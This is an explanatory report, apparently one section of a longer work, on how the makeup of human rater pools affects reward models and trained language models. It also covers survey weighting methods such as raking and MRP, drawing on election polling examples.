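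## How does the makeup of the rater pool change the trained model?

Training can magnify or erase a small difference between groups of raters, depending largely on how evenly opinion is split and which answers the raters had to choose between.

### One score for everyone

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y depends on the difference between their scores:

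$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{e^{r(X)}}{e^{r(X)}+e^{r(Y)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(X)-r(Y))}}$$

Equal scores give X a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives it 73 percent. Developers look for the scores that minimise the loss, which is the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The loss is high when the formula gives a low probability to the choices that raters actually made. If a share *p* of raters choose X, the loss is lowest when the formula also gives X a probability of *p*, which happens when

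$$r(X)-r(Y)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula does not include who made each choice, so *p* depends on the mix of raters. Suppose group A prefers X 60 percent of the time and group B 20 percent. The pool is 80 percent A, while the target population is half A and half B.

| | Share from group A | Share preferring X | r(X) − r(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | 80% | 52% | 0.08 |
| Population | 50% | 40% | −0.41 |

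The pool gives X the higher score, although 60 percent of the population prefers Y. Any pool that is more than 75 percent A would produce the same wrong ranking.

The next stage of training can turn this slight lead into a large one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the outcome. Training multiplies the odds that the model writes X instead of Y by $e^{\beta(r(X)-r(Y))}$, where β is larger when developers let the model move further from its starting point in pursuit of reward. A model that starts out equally likely to write either answer would write X 52 percent of the time with β at 1, matching the pool's choices, 69 percent with β at 10, and 98 percent with β at 50. If it were trained on the whole population's ratings instead, with β at 10, it would write X only 2 percent of the time.

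### Minorities with strong views

Raters usually compare many answers, and the highest score then doesn't always go to the majority's favourite. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when a reward model lacks information about something that affects raters' choices, such as who they are, its scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, so real reward models follow this rule only approximately.

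For example, suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.60. Only 40 percent of raters prefer Y to X, but every rater prefers Y to Z, so Y's count is (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70 and it gets the highest reward. Without Z, X would have won. The majority could also make X win by falsely ranking Y last, which would cut Y's count to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

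The minority got its way here because it ranked X last. But a Borda count uses only an answer's place in each rater's ranking, so it doesn't distinguish mild dislike from serious harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from poor families. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly.

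In an invented example, the information is worth −1 to 80 percent of users and +10 to the other 20 percent. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But a reply with the information loses 80 percent of comparisons, and its reward is 1.39 lower than that of a reply without it. If 80 percent of the target population is also well off, a perfectly representative pool would produce the same result.

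Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. Numerical scores could if people used the scale in the same way, but that is doubtful because raters differ widely in how harsh they are. Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always an improvement, since it would also favour people with extreme views.

### Whose opinions models reflect

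If raters' opinions carry over into the trained model, its answers should resemble those of the groups that did the rating. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, they measured how closely each model's answers matched those of 60 groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, a base model trained only on internet text, with its text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback.

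| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model was further from all four groups, but less so from liberals and people with high incomes. This was partly because it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden. It gave the most common liberal answer but did not reflect the range of opinion among liberals.

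OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched groups that resembled the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the raters were the cause, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. Their results also weigh against a simple link, since a feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled the base models. People aged 65 and over were a poor match for every model, including base models trained without ratings, so the shortage of older raters can't fully explain the mismatch.

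Reward models gave nearly the opposite result. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models from 2023 on 493 of the Pew questions. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models (the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67). This pattern looks more like that of the base models of 2023 than that of the feedback-trained ones. It may be partly an artefact of the measure, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over the answer options will match whichever groups are most divided.

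A model's lean may also disappear on another subject. The liberal-leaning OpenAI models, for example, matched conservatives on religion. Boelaert and colleagues, cited in *Population Fidelity* (2026), found that the groups a model favours vary arbitrarily between models and topics.

Newer models also differ from the public. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries, including Egypt, India and Mexico. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. This overstates the disagreement because each model's single answer to a question was compared with the varied answers of a country's people. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question,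 either answer has a gap of 0.5.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by sampling many answers. They asked three base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, and the finished version of each, to answer 59 economic questions as members of the public would. In every pair, the finished version's answers were further from real opinion. For Qwen3-14B, the gap was 0.26 for the base model and 0.46 for the finished version. When the models answered as members of particular groups, such as Republicans, the finished versions made the groups about twice as different from one another as they really are, while the base models made them about 30 percent too similar. Yet two of the three finished versions were better than their base models at stating what percentage of people would choose each option. So the extra training that produced the finished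 versions had narrowed what the models wrote without removing the information they held about public opinion.

### Raters or something else?

Comparing base and finished models can't isolate the raters' effect, because the finished models have also learned from example answers, written guidelines and feedback from other AI models. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant.

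| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Who gives the ratings | Prompts, answers, instructions and starting model |
| Pretraining data | The base model | Ratings and training method |
| Example answers | The set of examples | Base model and training method |
| Written guidelines | The instructions, assigned to raters at random | Rater pool, answers and starting model |
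| AI feedback | Whether a person or an AI model judges | Answers, instructions and starting model |

In the first of these experiments, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate replies to prompts about gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*). They then trained seven small models separately on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic replies than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings wrote more emotionally aware replies than those trained on conservatives', as did models trained on White participants' ratings compared with those trained on Black participants'. The differences were all between 3 and 5 percentage points.

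The direction seems odd because Black and conservative participants had judged the replies more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did. A plausible explanation is that lenient raters approve weaker replies, which the model then learns from. The differences are real but small compared with the effect of how the ratings were combined. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points for training on the majority verdict for each reply. GPT-4o-mini, an AI model, did the scoring, so the results also depend on how it classifies toxicity, though it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time.

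In the second experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical ratings. They then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. In existing reward models from a single developer, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for those built on Llama and "Love" for those built on Gemma. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many didn't close the gap between either model and a third base model, Qwen. One-word answers are an artificial test, but they show that two companies could hire the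 same raters and end up with different values in their reward models.

The example answers a model learns from can affect it more than ratings do. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama and Qwen models' positions on subjects such as immigration throughout training. Learning from WildChat, which contains real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points. Learning from Alpaca, which contains examples written by an AI model, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. These changes came early in training and matched the examples, since 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. WildChat's neutrality probably came from the OpenAI chatbot, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the Llama model learned this habit from another AI model, without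 any rater expressing a view.

Later training on preference data changed these positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly overstates it, because one of the three methods they tried raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. On immigration, the increases were between 2 and 18 points. The effect was generally small whether the preferences came from people or from AI models, but the two datasets contained different prompts and answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of AI feedback.

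None of these experiments varied the written guidelines. For InstructGPT, the effects of the guidelines and the raters are hard to separate even in principle, because OpenAI picked raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers. A rater from a different background who passed the same screening might have made similar choices.

### When the answers are nearly alike

Bhatia and colleagues traced the small effect of preference data to the similarity between the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets, which usually differ in length or tone but take much the same position. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one training method raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. The reinforcement-learning method behind early RLHF still barely changed the model, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

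The two-group example explains why similar answers make the raters' backgrounds less important. If *a* is group A's share, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group that prefer X, an unrepresentative pool changes the result by

$$(a_{\text{pool}}-a_{\text{population}})\times(p_A-p_B)$$

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 points. If X and Y are so alike that the groups' preferences differ by only 2 points, the same skewed pool changes the result by 0.6 points, so recruiting a representative pool would make almost no difference.

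*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, measured how alike AI models' answers are. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of a set of everyday requests, they chose between answers that the researchers had picked to reflect different values. The paper placed people's choices and the models' answers on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely over both scales. When 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41 percent of the people.

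Raters can't choose a kind of answer that no model offers. For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a reply that draws on their faith, but the candidate answers may not include one. Developers usually sample candidate answers independently. When the researchers did this, only 15 percent of their sets of four contained an answer with traditional values. Their remedy, which they call negatively correlated sampling, is to ask one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", so that each answer makes a similar one less likely.

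| Sets of four with at least one answer reflecting | Independent sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Security | 30% | 53% |

The researchers then trained models towards each set of values. With independently sampled answers, the trained models matched the intended values better than the originals only about half the time, as expected by chance, even when the candidate answers came from 21 different models. With the new method and a single model, the figure rose to between 70 and 90 percent. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiments show that a model can learn such values from a wider choice of answers, but not how much it would learn from human raters.

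The dataset itself contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 human raters. About 2,200 of the raters form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which gives researchers more data per person for modeling individual tastes.

By the formula above, a wider choice of answers increases the effect of the pool's makeup, because groups disagree more about answers that differ in values. A company that widened the choice but kept a skewed pool could end up with a more skewed model than before.

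### Alternatives to one average

A reward model can represent disagreement among raters instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer, without data on who had given which rating. Developers can then favour answers whose lowest predicted scores are still high, since few raters would strongly object to them. The model was tested on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25 percent of the time. Using the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13 percent, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68 to 66 percent. The method still needs a varied pool, because the predicted range reflects only the views of people who gave ratings.

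Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group and then choose how much weight each gets. In the two-group example, they would learn that X appeals to 60 percent of A and 20 percent of B, and could weight the groups equally whatever their shares of the pool. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier method, Jury Learning, that predicts individual raters' judgments and then draws a "jury" whose makeup the developer sets. Such methods need a record of each rater's background and enough ratings from every group, and they work only if background predicts judgment. Orlikowski and colleagues found that single traits added nothing to predictions of how raters judged toxic comments, but *Modeling Human Perspectives* found, using the same data, that combinations of traits contributed substantially. With these methods, the pool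 no longer has to match the population's proportions, but the raters from each group still have to be typical of that group.

Another option is to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, a method cited by Ali and colleagues. If the model in the example always wrote Y, it would satisfy 40 percent of A and 80 percent of B. Writing X half the time would satisfy 50 percent of each, which is the best possible result for the worse-off group. In a population split evenly between A and B, this lowers average satisfaction from 60 to 50 percent. The method ignores group sizes, so the excess of people from A in the pool doesn't affect the result. But someone has to decide what counts as a group, and a very small one with unusual tastes could determine the outcome for everyone. A group with few raters could also do so if chance made its measured satisfaction too low.

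Letting users steer the model, which seems to avoid the choice between groups, has worked only modestly. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that telling models to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match but didn't remove any of the disparities between groups. Elle found no evidence that similar prompts corrected the reward models. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that steering narrows the gaps but can't eliminate them. When Wedgwood and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which country the user came from, the gap between its answers and that country's shrank by 0.007. Asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced the gap by 0.073. Telling Qwen3 the user's country moved its answers slightly further from that country's.

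Not all of this is a failure, since few people want a chatbot to change its opinions when it hears where they live. Steering that works also has drawbacks. Users have to disclose something about themselves and may get stereotyped answers, like the exaggerated groups that Grief-Albert and colleagues found. It could also leave people hearing only views they already hold. Many users will never change the settings, so developers still have to decide whose preferences the default answers should follow.

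## What can weighting repair, and what does it cost?

Once an organiser has decided whose views a result should represent, weighting is the cheapest way to bring a skewed pool's results closer to those views, because it needs no new participants. It requires data on each participant's traits and reliable figures for how common those traits are in the target population. Election pollsters have the longest public record of using weighting, since every election shows how well their corrections worked.

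### One trait

Suppose a pool of 800 men and 200 women is meant to represent a population split evenly between the sexes. The men rate something 60 out of 100 on average, and the women rate it 40. The pool's raw mean is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, while the population's is 50.

Post-stratification is the simplest kind of weighting. The analyst divides people into groups whose true sizes are available, usually from a census, and gives everyone in a group the weight

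$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the pool}}$$

Each man then counts as 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 of a person and each woman as 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted mean is 50, which is correct.

The price is noise. Two hundred women now supply half the result, so it matters more which women happened to take part. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

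$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{n}{1+\text{CV}^2}$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 640, or 64 percent of the pool. The margin of error is 25 percent wider than it would be for 1,000 people with equal weights. Kish's figure covers only this extra noise, whereas the effective sample sizes that come from Meng's identity count the bias as well.

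So far the women who took part have been typical of all women. Suppose instead that they average 48, perhaps because women who like the subject are more willing to join, while women in general still average 40. The raw mean is now 57.6 and the weighted mean is 54, so weighting only cuts the error by about half, from 7.6 points to 4. Of the original 7.6 points, 6 came from having too many men and 1.6 from the participating women's higher average. Weighting removes the 6 points but raises the 1.6 to 4, because it makes each woman count 2.5 times as much.

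Weighting can make a result worse. If the women who took part averaged 30, the raw mean would be 54 and the weighted mean 45. The surplus of men offsets the women's unusually low scores in the raw mean, and weighting corrects only the surplus.

### Several traits at once

Most pools are skewed on more than one trait. An analyst can post-stratify on every combination of traits, but the number of groups grows quickly, and population figures for the combinations may not exist. Raking needs only population totals for each trait separately. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the first trait's totals, then the second's, which usually disturbs the first match, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

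Suppose that 600 of the 800 men and 100 of the 200 women are under 40, and that half of the population is under 40. The table shows how much each group counts after each step.

| Step | Men under 40 | Men 40 and over | Women under 40 | Women 40 and over | Share of men | Share under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 70% |
| Match sex | 375 | 125 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 63% |
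| Match age | 300 | 167 | 200 | 333 | 47% | 50% |
| Match sex again | 321 | 179 | 188 | 312 | 50% | 51% |
| After more rounds | 317 | 183 | 183 | 317 | 50% | 50% |

Adding the second trait lowers the effective sample size from 640 to 597. The total for each trait now matches the population, but combinations of traits may still be off. Raking preserves the pool's tendency for men to be younger than women, so if men and women in the population have the same mix of ages, young men and older women each count as 317 people when they should count as 250. An analyst who has population figures for pairs of traits can rake on those too.

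Propensity weighting reaches the same goal by estimating how likely each kind of person is to be in the pool. The analyst combines the pool with a reference dataset representing the population and trains a model to predict whether each record came from the pool or the reference data. A person's weight is the estimated probability that their record came from the reference data divided by the estimated probability that it came from the pool. With a reference set of 500 men and 500 women, 800 of the 1,300 men in the combined file come from the pool, so a man's weight is (500/1,300) / (800/1,300) = 0.625, as before. The method is more useful with a dozen traits, because the model can pick up combinations that the analyst didn't specify. But it needs a reference file of individual records containing all the traits, and it can produce some very large weights.

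Matching uses a similar reference file. For each person in a representative target sample, the analyst picks the most similar participant, then discards everyone left over. In the example, a pool with only 200 women could supply 200 man-woman pairs, which keeps 400 people and discards 600 men. Weighting leaves a larger effective sample of 640, so matching is the worse choice here unless the discarded men were poor matches anyway.

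### When some groups are nearly empty

With enough traits, many groups contain one person or nobody. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with this in two stages. A regression model first estimates the average answer in every group from its traits. The analyst then combines those estimates according to the groups' sizes in the population:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

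Here $N_j$ is the number of people in group *j* in the population and $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's estimate for that group. The gain comes from the first stage. In the simplest version, the estimate for a group with $n_j$ participants is a compromise between their own average and what the model predicts from similar people:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{n_j}{n_j+k}\times\text{group's average} + \frac{k}{n_j+k}\times\text{prediction}$$

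The constant *k* is the variance of answers within a group divided by the variance of the groups' true averages around the predictions. Suppose only four of the 200 women are over 65, their answers average 60, and the model predicts 40 for them from the answers of younger women and older men. If *k* is 4, the estimate is 50. With 96 such women, it would be just over 59, because their own answers would outweigh the prediction. Four unusual participants therefore can't distort the result much, even if their group is large in the population.

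The best-known success of MRP began with an extremely skewed pool. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used a daily poll open to users of Microsoft's Xbox game console during the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign. About 346,000 people gave 750,000 interviews. Men made up 93 percent of participants but 47 percent of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 percent of participants but 19 percent of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52 percent of the two-party vote.

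Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the 2008 election, with about two participants per group. They took the size of each group from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, because the census doesn't ask about party. On the day before the election, their adjusted national figure was 0.6 points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points.

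The Xbox pool had to be so large because weighting reduces the effective sample size. By Kish's formula, correcting the sex ratio alone, with weights of about 0.5 for men and 7.6 for women, would reduce it to 24 percent of the pool. The effective sample size would still be about 81,000 for the Xbox pool, but only about 235 for a rating project with 1,000 participants and the same skew.

The study covers a single election, and Wang and colleagues published the method after the result was known, though they used only data available beforehand. It also had three exceptionally good predictors in party, ideology and past vote. Most people vote for the same party as last time. Among Democrats who voted for Obama in 2008, owning an Xbox is unlikely to have made much difference to their vote in 2012, so owners adequately represented non-owners.

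### Which traits are worth using

In the example with men and women, weighting worked because sex affected both who took part and what they answered. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, proved that a trait must be related to both if weighting on it is to reduce bias. Their four cases look like this when the trait is sex:

| | Men and women answer alike | Men and women answer differently |
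|---|---|---|
| They take part equally often | No effect | Less noise |
| They take part unequally | More noise, same bias | Less bias, usually less noise |

If men and women both averaged 50, the raw mean would already be right, and weights of 0.625 and 2.5 would reduce the effective sample by 36 percent without correcting any bias. This probably happened when LEAP weighted its experts by employer and by ties to Effective Altruism. Those traits strongly affected who joined the panel but had little effect on what they forecast, so the results barely changed.

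The right-hand column is more surprising, because people usually expect weighting to reduce bias but add noise. Kish's formula assumes that the trait is unrelated to the answer. When the two are related, weighting also removes the noise that comes from how many men a sample happens to contain. If answers within each sex have a standard deviation of 10, the weighted mean of the 1,000 participants is slightly less noisy than the raw mean, and as precise as the unweighted mean of 1,280 people drawn at random. With a standard deviation of 20, the weighted mean would be noisier than the raw mean, but in any pool of more than a handful of people, removing 6 points of bias improves accuracy far more than the added noise reduces it.

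Little and Vartivarian therefore advise choosing traits mainly for how well they predict the answer, and only secondarily for how well they predict who responds. Many projects reverse these priorities by comparing their participants with the census and weighting on whichever demographic groups are scarce.

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) of Pew Research Center tested how much the choice of weighting method and traits matters. They bought more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, such as the share of adults who smoke or own their home. They tried raking, matching, propensity weighting and four combinations of these, each with two sets of traits. The first set held only age, sex, race, education and region, and the second added party, ideology,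 voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians. No official survey records all of these traits, so they built an artificial population by filling in the missing ones with statistical predictions.

The raw answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Demographic weighting reduced that to about 7.6, and adding the political traits reduced it by a further 1.4 points. The best procedure still left an error of 6 points, so it removed only about 30 percent of the bias. Replacing raking with a more elaborate method never reduced the error by more than 0.3 points. The best procedure with 8,000 participants was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best with 2,000.

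These averages combine topics with very different results. On questions about political engagement, such as whether people had voted, the average error was 22.3 points. Demographic weighting reduced it by 2.9 points, and also weighting on the political traits reduced it by another 8.8. Little and Vartivarian's rule predicts this, because voter registration is closely tied both to voting and to willingness to answer surveys. Even after weighting, the samples overstated turnout in the 2014 election by 17 points, though some of that may come from people who falsely claimed to have voted.

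Weighting made the answers on personal finances less accurate. Panel members were better educated than the public but also poorer. People with postgraduate degrees were over-represented by 6 points, while people in households earning $100,000 or more were under-represented by 8 points. Correcting for education gave more weight to less educated people, who tend to have lower incomes, so the sample looked even poorer. As with the women who averaged 30, two errors had partly cancelled each other out before weighting. Mercer and colleagues suggest fixing this by weighting on something closer to people's economic situation.

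They also measured how much weighting reduced precision. With 2,000 participants, the average margin of error rose from 1.3 points before weighting to 1.9 after raking on both sets of traits. Since precision depends on the square root of the sample size, that increase is equivalent to losing slightly more than half of the participants. The lost precision was still minor compared with the remaining bias of 6 points.

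Analysts can also disagree about which weights are right. In Pew's samples, adding political traits to the weighting lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, from 51 to 46 percent. Chooi cites a 2016 experiment in which different but reasonable weightings of the same raw poll gave very different forecasts. Readers can't tell from a single weighted figure how much it depends on such choices, so it helps to publish the raw result and a few alternatives too.

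### When the missing people differ within each group

Weighting did not make the American vaccination surveys of 2021 accurate. The Census Bureau's estimate was off by 14 percentage points even though, as Bradley and colleagues point out, the bureau weighted its survey by both education and race, the obvious possible sources of error.

The weights for the Facebook survey left out education, but adding it would not have removed the survey's 17-point error. The share of adults without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low, so correcting it would change the result by about a fifth of the gap between graduates' and non-graduates' vaccination rates. If graduates' rate was 20 points higher, the correction would be 4 points. Removing the whole error would require a gap of 85 points, which is not believable. Most of the error must have come from vaccinated people being more likely to respond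 than unvaccinated people with the same level of education, or from how people reported their vaccinations.

Trust in public institutions is one plausible cause, because it could make people more willing both to answer an official survey and to accept an officially recommended vaccine. No census measures this trust, so the Census Bureau had no population figure to weight to.

The survey's own statistics would not have shown how inaccurate its estimate was. If uneven weights had halved the effective size of a week's 250,000 Facebook responses, Kish's formula would still have given an effective sample of 125,000 people, which implies a tiny margin of error. In April, the estimate was about as accurate as one from fewer than 10 people chosen at random.

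### Elections since 2024

Pollsters have increasingly weighted on past vote, which worked well in the Xbox study. To review how this worked in the 2024 presidential election, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2025), the pollsters' professional body, reweighted raw samples from many pollsters in the same way. Among samples that recorded how people had voted in 2020, the raw answers overstated the Democrats by 9.9 points on average. Demographic weights reduced this bias to 5.1 points, about half its original size, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, about a third, on nearly the same samples.

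Published polls were more accurate in 2024 than in the previous two presidential elections, with an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 5.3 in 2020. But they still leaned towards the Democrats by 2.7 points, and some firms that didn't weight by past vote did just as well as those that did. The firms that did used many different methods, which makes the comparison between the two groups hard to interpret.

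Part of the remaining error was within groups. In Republican-leaning counties, Republicans were less likely to end up in a poll than their Democratic neighbours. A pollster who weighted up these counties because the sample had too few people from them would have given extra influence to the Democrats living there. Weighting by 2020 vote helps with this, but not for people who hadn't voted in 2020. Many of them voted Republican in 2024, and pollsters underestimated how many would turn out.

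Similar weights also made the polls more alike. In the closest states, presidential polls typically differed from one another by 2.3 points in 2024, down from 3.3 in 2020. AAPOR attributes the agreement to similar methods and found no sign that pollsters had copied one another. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because a flaw in a shared method moves every poll in the same direction, just as forecasters who start from the same figure share any error in it.

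In the midterm elections of November 2026, for example, polls got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage, according to Keeter's (2026) report for Pew, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) puts the average miss at 3.5 points, compared with a typical 2.8 since 1998, and reports that the overall error favoured the Republicans for the first time since 2012. Accuracy varied between firms: *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares the final polls of five organisations in six close Senate races and reports average errors from 2.1 to 7.15 points, though some of the five had polled only four of the races.

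One possible explanation is that Democrats had become less willing to answer, in which case past vote would have been the wrong trait to weight by, or a badly measured one. Morris, who runs a poll, checked this with its data. The poll weighted all adults so that their recalled votes matched Donald Trump's win in 2024. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, recalled 2024 votes put Kamala Harris 5.2 points ahead of Trump. A large survey of people who did vote in 2026 found that she had led by about 5. The same group of definite voters also favoured the Democrats for the House of Representatives by 15.2 points, and the result was heading for about 14. Yet the final published poll gave the Democrats a lead of 12.

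So the weights seem to have worked, and the error came in the next step, when pollsters estimated who would vote. Morris found the largest errors in models that relied most on whether people had voted in the past. His check is limited because he was judging his own poll against data that also came from a survey, and Trump voters who had switched sides might have avoided both. But if Morris is right, the 2026 polls show a separate way for weighting to fail, in which the analyst adjusts a good sample to the wrong population. A company could make the same mistake by weighting its raters to match its current users while the product is spreading to different kinds of people.

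A change in who responds can also make opinions appear to change. In 2012, polls showed large swings after the first presidential debate. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues) found that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than how people intended to vote. Surveys about AI could show similar false swings if an alarming news story made worried people more willing to answer for a week or two. Weighting every wave to the same fixed traits would help, provided those traits reflected how worried people were.

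### What could replace past vote?

Past vote is useful for weighting because it predicts the next vote, it is related to who answers polls, and election officials publish the true totals. No known trait has all three of these properties for opinions about AI, but several have one or two.

| Trait | Related to taking part? | Related to the answer? | Population figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Varies between pools | Yes, the strongest of three traits in HUMAINE's model rankings | Census |
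| Attitude to AI | Yes, in one proposed survey panel | Probably | A random survey could supply one |
| Time spent thinking about AI's social effects | Suspected | Yes, a median extinction risk of 9% against 5% | None |
| Region of first degree (AI researchers) | Probably | Yes, 11 years' difference on HLMI | Someone could look it up |
| Signing a public letter about AI risk (AI researchers) | Unknown, but checkable | Probably strongly | Someone could count it |

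Demographic traits are the easiest to weight by and probably the least effective, except on subjects that divide the groups, such as race. Weighting by them will usually change answers to everyday questions little and add some noise.

The signatures look most like a vote, but weighting by them can correct only so much because few researchers have signed. Suppose that 12 percent of the participants in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had signed, compared with 8 percent of everyone invited, and that 90 percent of the signatories saw at least a 5 percent risk of an extremely bad outcome. About 53 percent of the other participants would then have to have seen such a risk to produce the survey's overall figure of 57.8 percent. Weighting the signatories down to 8 percent would lower that figure only to 56.3 percent, even though they were overrepresented by half. Weighting by past vote can correct much more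 because it divides most of the electorate into two large and very different groups.

For preference data, the closest equivalent would be earlier choices between AI answers. A company could show a random sample of the target population a few pairs of answers that divide people, and include the same pairs in its raters' work. It could then weight the raters so that their choices on those pairs matched the random sample's.

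Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer the longer reply in such a pair, but only 45 percent of the random sample do. Raters who chose the longer reply get a weight of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and the others get 0.55 / 0.40 = 1.375. On a new pair, 80 percent of the raters who chose the longer reply prefer answer X, as do 30 percent of the others. Support for X is then 60 percent before weighting and 52.5 percent after. Weighting moves the estimate by 7.5 points and leaves an effective sample size of 91 percent of the actual one. This is a much better tradeoff than weighting by sex gave in the first example, because the weights are less extreme and the trait predicts the answer better.

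The method would still work only if raters who choose the longer reply are typical of everyone who would choose it. The company would also need a good random sample to estimate the 45 percent, and that figure would go out of date. Mercer and colleagues warn that weighting to an old split between the parties can hide real changes in public opinion. Tastes in chatbot replies may change faster than party loyalties, so the company would have to repeat the random survey regularly.

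## Does recruiting different people work better than weighting?

If the women who took part differ from those who didn't, weighting can't fix the sample. Recruitment can fix it only if it reaches the women who stayed away, and many common ways of getting more responses mostly attract more of the same people. In American tests, even after weighting, panels that began with a random sample had about half the error of opt-in panels, which people sign up for on their own.

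### Higher response rates

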